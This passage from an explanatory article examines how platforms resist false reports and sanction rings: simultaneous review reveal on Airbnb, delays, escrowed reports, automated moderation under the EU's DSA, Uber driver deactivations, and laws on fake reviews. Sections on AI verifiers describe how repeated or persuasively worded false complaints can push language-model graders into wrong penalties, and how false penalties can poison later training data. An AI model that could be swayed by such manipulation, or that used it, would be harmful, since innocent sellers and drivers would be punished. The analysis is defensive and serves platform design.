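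The payments may be too small to deter even a lone liar. A diner who falsely reports a dirty kitchen loses 11 cents on average, so to deter a rival who would gain $10 from the lie, the platform would have to multiply the payments by about 90 and pay honest diners an average of $83 per review. It could save money by subtracting a fixed amount from every payment, but honest diners would then sometimes owe the platform, which brings back the problem with deposits. The platform also has to know the probabilities in advance, and it seldom knows how many kitchens are dirty.

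### Revealing both ratings at once

Changing when people see a report has much smaller drawbacks. Guests and hosts on Airbnb review each other, and each side could once read the other's review before writing its own. In May 2014, the company began an experiment that hid both reviews for some randomly chosen hosts until both sides had written one or time had run out. Airbnb adopted a version with a 14-day limit for the whole site that July, according to *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021).

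Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report in *Tit for Tat?* that guests gave hosts 31% fewer one-star ratings when reviews were hidden. Hiding reviews was meant to make criticism safer, but it also prevented some one-star ratings that guests would have given in revenge for a host's criticism. Milder criticism became more common. Guests wrote 12% more reviews with negative text and hosts wrote 17% more, while guests' average rating fell by 0.25%.

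These changes are small in absolute terms. The appendix to the journal article *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) shows that the share of guest reviews with five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share with negative text rose from 13% to 14%.

People also reviewed more, apparently because they wanted to see what the other side had written. Guests who had not reviewed first became 39% more likely to write a review within a day of the host's, and hosts became 74% more likely to write one within a day of the guest's. Hiding information usually reduces participation, so this defence avoids a common drawback.

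However, Fradkin and colleagues found no reduction in adverse selection, meaning the more honest reviews did not help people avoid low-quality participants. On eBay, service improved after sellers could no longer retaliate. Perhaps retaliation had distorted Airbnb's ratings too little for removing it to matter much.

Simultaneous disclosure also works only when two people review each other. It doesn't stop a competitor with a fake account, or a guest who threatens a bad review before writing one.

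### Delays and hidden totals

Delaying publication makes it harder for attackers to react to what others have reported. X releases its rating data 48 hours late, so an attacker can only estimate the current scores. A platform can also publish reports in batches, so that a target who dealt with thirty people that week can't easily tell which of them complained.

Delaying a public signal makes it less useful when the harm happens quickly. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it took about 48 hours. If X held every note back for two days to look for coordinated ratings, it would lose most of the benefit of displaying notes.

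Hiding running totals removes the cue that leads people to copy earlier voters and denies attackers a visible result. Wirzburger criticises YouTube for no longer showing how many people disliked a video, because viewers can't see that others share their objection. Viewers also lose a quick warning that a video may be misleading.

Hiding totals could even make a false report last longer. The users who corrected false downvotes in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment might not have done so if the site had hidden the score.

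### Keeping a report sealed until a second one arrives

Under an *escrow* rule, the platform keeps a report sealed until someone else reports the same target. This helps victims who would speak up if they knew they weren't alone, because nobody has to go first in public. The reports are also better evidence than two public accusations. If both describe the same unusual detail, the second reporter can't have copied it, because the first report was sealed.

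A liar can abuse the rule by filing both reports under different names, or by filing one and waiting for someone else's mistaken report to open the escrow. Suppose a rival files a sealed false report against a seller with 100 other customers, each of whom has a 1% chance of filing a mistaken report during the year. The chance that at least one of them opens the escrow is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). For a seller with ten other customers, it is 10%. Popular sellers are therefore the easiest targets, even though they have more satisfied customers than other sellers.

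The platform can reduce this risk by letting sealed reports expire, or by treating a match as a reason to investigate instead of as proof. Neither change helps a victim whose offender harmed nobody else, because that victim's report will never be matched. An offender who knows the rule can also avoid a match by stopping at one victim.

### What people can't learn from a hidden signal

Sealing a report keeps attackers from studying it but also keeps observers from learning from it. A sealed report also does little to deter an offender, who may never find out that it exists. Players in Xiao and Houser's experiment contributed less when penalties were private than when there were none, and Vinitsky and colleagues' learning agents did worse without the public record.

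A platform can soften this trade-off because attackers and observers don't need exactly the same information. A newcomer learning a rule has to know what somebody did, that it led to a penalty and why. The running total and the order in which reports arrived mainly help people planning the next report. A platform could hide these while a case is open, then publish the finding and the reason for it.

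Reporters' names are harder to deal with, because hiding them protects sanction rings as well as honest reporters. Keeping the formula secret also has a drawback. Selvam and colleagues say X can't make its scores much harder to predict without giving up some of its openness, which they relied on to find the weakness.

Hiding a case weakens deterrence to some extent until the case becomes public, even with the best choice of what to hide. If a seller cheats on Monday and no complaint is public until Friday, customers spend four days not knowing about it, and cheating appears to other sellers to go unpunished during that time.

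## When an AI system decides the penalty

Harm can spread quickly while a report waits for a person to check it, so many platforms let software impose penalties immediately. The European Union's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons for each restriction, and most platforms must also send that statement to a public database. At one recent count, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms, covering about six months. The platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

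Most of these decisions probably weren't punishments for misconduct. According to Maynard's *DSA statements of reasons*, Google Shopping files the large majority of the statements, almost all of them about product listings that its marketplace doesn't cover.

### How much enforcement is automatic

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed about their moderation decisions in the second half of 2025. TikTok classed 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram classed none that way, although their transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it typically made them almost instantly.

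It is also unclear how many penalties begin with a user's report. Facebook attributes 99.9% of its decisions to its own initiative. Snapchat's entries in the database include 1.76 million actions that followed users' notices of illegal content, but its transparency report for the same period lists 2,961. With discrepancies this large, outsiders can't tell how often a false report leads to an automated penalty.

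Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The site also reported TikTok's claim that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the previous six months were "confirmed as correct". If that rate still held, software wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in the first half of 2026.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through online platforms' own systems and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. The 30% isn't an error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and many who were wronged never appeal. It also combines decisions by software with decisions by people.

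An independent body disagreed with the platforms more often. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre overturned 59% of the 2,907 decisions where it could examine the content. The share was 52% when a platform had removed content and 63% when it had left up content a user objected to. A platform that penalised people for every rejected report would therefore have punished many reporters who were right.

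### Drivers who lose their accounts

For a ride-hailing driver, a suspended account means losing a job. Uber acknowledges that some customers make false accusations, often to get a refund. It tries to identify customers who complain to get refunds, and disregards their allegations when it rates drivers or decides whether to deactivate them. This defence depends on a pattern of behaviour, so it does little against a customer who lies once.

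*Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), a decision by Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, concerns a complaint of that kind. A rider told Uber that Hotak had threatened the passengers with a baseball bat. Hotak said he had asked them to leave because they were using drugs in his car, and that they had assaulted him. He denied having a weapon and reported the incident to the police. Uber deactivated his account about two weeks later and reinstated him in May 2025, after he had gone to the tribunal. Uber accepted that it couldn't show the deactivation had been fair, and the tribunal ordered it to restore his lost pay.

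*Uber driver Michael was assaulted by passengers* (Ittimani, 2026) reports that other Australian drivers blame an automated system for unfair deactivations. In another case, the tribunal found that Uber had told a driver too little about the allegations and had not investigated them properly (*Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving*, Sadler, 2026). Drivers can hardly disprove a complaint if they don't know which trip it concerns.

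Figures conflict on how often deactivated drivers win their appeals. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* describes a New York survey in which 95% of the 154 Uber drivers who had appealed remained deactivated. The Independent Drivers Guild, which runs an appeals process there, disputed the survey and said 90% of its own cases had ended in reinstatement. Marketplaces seem to publish even less about the sellers they suspend.

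### Filing the same lie again

Checking a complaint with an automated verifier takes so little effort that a platform can examine complaints it would once have ignored. The verifier can also apply the same standard to every complaint, which a tired reviewer might not do.

Filing reports is also getting easier. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) develops instructions for language models that help people report illegal content under the DSA. The models have to give arguments both for and against filing. Such tools could help victims who don't know which law applies, but a liar can use a similar tool and ignore the arguments against filing.

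Suppose a verifier wrongly upholds 5% of false reports, and a rival files 20 of them against one innocent seller. If the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that it upholds at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it always gives the same answer to the same accusation, repeating that accusation leaves the chance at 5%.

However, an attacker who finds an accusation that a consistent verifier wrongly accepts may be able to use it against everyone. The table shows how many of 1,000 innocent sellers each kind of verifier would punish.

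| Verifier's errors | One false report per seller | Twenty false reports per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Independent each time | 50 | 642 |
| The same each time for a given seller | 50 | 50 |
| The same for all sellers, and the attacker has found one | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last row is an extreme case, because most accusations depend partly on facts about the seller. But it shows why a single uniform verifier can be riskier than a team of reviewers with the same error rate. The reviewers make different mistakes, so an attacker can't count on any particular mistake. If several platforms use the same model, the same accusation might also succeed on all of them.

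A platform can limit repeated filing by refusing to reopen a rejected accusation without new evidence. It can also require two different verifiers to agree. If each wrongly upholds 5% of false reports and their errors are independent, both will uphold only 0.25%, and the chance that at least one of 20 false reports succeeds falls from 64% to 4.9%. But if each verifier upholds 90% of true reports, both will uphold only 81%. Two models with similar training may also make the same mistakes, in which case the second check adds little.

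### Does the wording of a complaint matter?

A verifier that reads complaints may be influenced by how persuasive they are. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested this on solutions to maths problems, where persuasive language should not affect the score. All 14 language models tested were noticeably susceptible and frequently gave inflated scores to incorrect solutions.

Language models can also ignore irrelevant information that influences people. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-4o to decide an appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in the precedent and in a legally irrelevant factor, whether the defendant was sympathetic. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o disregarded it and followed the precedent, as law students had done. Tests with other models largely confirmed the result.

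These findings are compatible, because the experiments tested different things. In the legal case, the irrelevant details were about the defendant, and the model had a precedent to follow. In the maths test, the persuasive language was part of the answer the model had to grade. A false report is more like the maths answer, since the liar writes the text that the verifier has to judge. But neither experiment used reports of rule-breaking, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

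Suttle and Lillis (2026) argue in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a judge should be open to good arguments without simply siding with the better advocate, so a verifier that ignored all arguments would not be a good solution. They test models on 15 appeals that divided human judges and vary the skill of the advocate on each side. They also cite earlier research in which larger models and models designed for reasoning were harder to persuade. This is a problem for platforms that want to check every report cheaply with a small model, as in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations.

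A platform could ask the target to reply before the verifier decides, which would at least give the verifier two versions of events to compare. It could also base the decision on records, such as delivery data and messages, and give little weight to the complainant's description. But some victims have no evidence except their own description, and planted evidence can mislead even a verifier that never reads the description.

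### When past penalties train the next model

An enforcement model needs examples of violations to learn from, and past penalties are an obvious source. If some of those penalties resulted from false reports, those reports can influence the model's decisions about people whom nobody has accused.

Suppose a marketplace has two groups of sellers, A and B, and inspects 200 sellers a year. In both groups, one in ten inspections finds a violation. In the first year, the marketplace inspects 100 sellers from each group and penalises ten in each. A sanction ring's false reports lead to ten more penalties in group A. The marketplace then trains a model that divides inspections between the groups in proportion to their past penalties.

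Group A has 20 of the 30 penalties, so it gets two-thirds of the next year's inspections, or about 133. The inspectors find about 13 violations there and 7 in group B. The ratio of violations found is still about two to one, so the same split of inspections repeats every year even if the ring files no more false reports, and the gap widens if it does.

To find the problem, the marketplace would have to divide the number of penalties by the number of inspections, which gives 10% for both groups. Checking the later penalties individually would not reveal it, because all of them would be correct.

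This loop has a sound theoretical basis. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) used a mathematical model to show that software trained on discovered crime can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods, regardless of the true crime rates. But nobody seems to have measured a loop that began with false reports on a real platform. Measuring one would require the training data for successive models and a way to identify the false reports in it.

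Platforms can remove reversed penalties from the training data, but this corrects only the errors that people appealed. Some reversals are also poor training examples because they don't show that the user was innocent. Appeals Centre Europe decided 7,378 disputes (72%) in the user's favour by default, without examining the content, because the platform hadn't supplied it.

### What the law requires

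Under the DSA, a platform must warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, and then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. "Manifestly" means that a layperson could see the problem without analysis, so the rule works better against obvious nonsense than against plausible lies. A person with several Sybil identities can also evade the rule by spreading false reports among them.

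Under the DSA, the platform must consider both the number of unfounded submissions a person has made and their share of that person's total. This protects someone who reports often and honestly better than EscRepVote's escalating penalty does. How platforms apply the DSA's rule is harder to establish. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) cites earlier research in which platforms often failed to explain how they handled misuse of reporting tools.

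The DSA also requires platforms to tell users why they imposed a restriction and whether they used automation. Software may make the original decision alone, but platforms can't decide appeals solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise those decisions. The law doesn't require a person to read every appeal in full.

The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions don't comply with the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta disagrees with the finding.

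Drivers and other platform workers in the European Union get stronger protection under the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. People who oversee the automated systems must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

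A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits businesses from creating or selling fake reviews. It also prohibits paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, which includes paying for hostile reviews of a competitor. Businesses also may not knowingly make a false public accusation against a reviewer to get a review removed. Courts can impose fines of more than $50,000 per violation. In December 2025, the commission warned ten companies that they might be breaking the rule.

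The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews too, and requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. Osborne reports that it had opened several investigations into fake reviews by October 2026. Canada's Competition Bureau was also examining whether Amazon had a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews on its site, but had made no finding against the company.

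In January 2025, Google agreed under an older UK law to put warnings on the profiles of businesses that use fake reviews to improve their ratings. A competitor could try to trigger this public sanction by buying fake reviews for a rival. The American and British rules cover reviews but not reports to moderators, so much of the mass reporting on social media is outside their scope.

### Human review as a safeguard and a bottleneck

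The strongest argument for human review is how many decisions change on a second look. But a reviewer who sees that software has already flagged someone may just agree with it. ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) describes a driver whose new licence, which lacked the middle initial on the old one, Uber had treated as fraudulent. Uber reinstated the driver and several others after the broadcaster passed on their documents. The company said that detection systems may have flagged the drivers first, but that a human reviewer had made the errors.

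Uber also told ABC7 Chicago that it never deactivates a driver without human review. In The Star's *They were deactivated from delivering. Their finances were devastated* (2025), a company representative had said that people always reviewed safety cases, but that some deactivations were still automated. Uber may have changed its process between the two statements. Uber's *Fairness in the driver seat* promises that a person will evaluate every appeal. However, a drivers' organisation sued the company in April 2026, alleging that deactivated drivers had no real way to challenge its decisions (Wallace, *Rideshare Drivers United Sues Uber*, 2026).

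Human review is also slow and has limited capacity. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, and its decisions took 65 days on average. TikTok has reduced its moderation staff for the EU from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. If reviewers had spent one minute on each of the 165 million appeals under the DSA, the work would have occupied about 860 full-time staff for two years, or 8,600 at ten minutes each.

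Irrelevant submissions take up some of this time. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* shows that 144 of the 153 appeals reporters submitted to Tumblr in the second half of 2025 did not concern a decision on an earlier report. These appeals were few and may mostly reflect confusion, but somebody still had to sort through them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns more generally that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene.

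Suppose a platform receives 100,000 reports a month, of which 20,000 are true. Its reviewers can check 5,000, chosen at random, and judge 98% of those correctly. An AI verifier can check every report, but it upholds only 90% of true reports and wrongly upholds 5% of false ones. An attacker then adds another 100,000 false reports.

| Who checks | Correct penalties | Wrong penalties | Correct penalties after the flood | Wrong penalties after the flood |
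|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers only | 980 | 80 | 490 | 90 |
| AI verifier only | 18,000 | 4,000 | 18,000 | 9,000 |
| AI verifier, then reviewers | 4,009 | 18 | 3,267 | 33 |

During the flood, reviewers working alone catch half as many offenders because they spend more of their time on false reports. The AI verifier catches as many offenders as before but punishes more than twice as many innocent people. Using the verifier to choose cases for the reviewers leads to far fewer wrong penalties than using either alone, but most offenders still escape. The results in the last row also depend on reviewers staying just as careful after the software has upheld a report, which the Chicago cases give some reason to doubt.

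Even before the flood, the verifier upholds 22,000 reports and the reviewers can check only 5,000 of them. If the platform reviews the most-reported targets first, attackers can decide whom the reviewers look at. Reviewing the most severe penalties first gives attackers less control and protects the people with the most to lose. The platform could also review a few hundred randomly chosen cases each month, including reports the verifier rejected, to find out how often the verifier is wrong.
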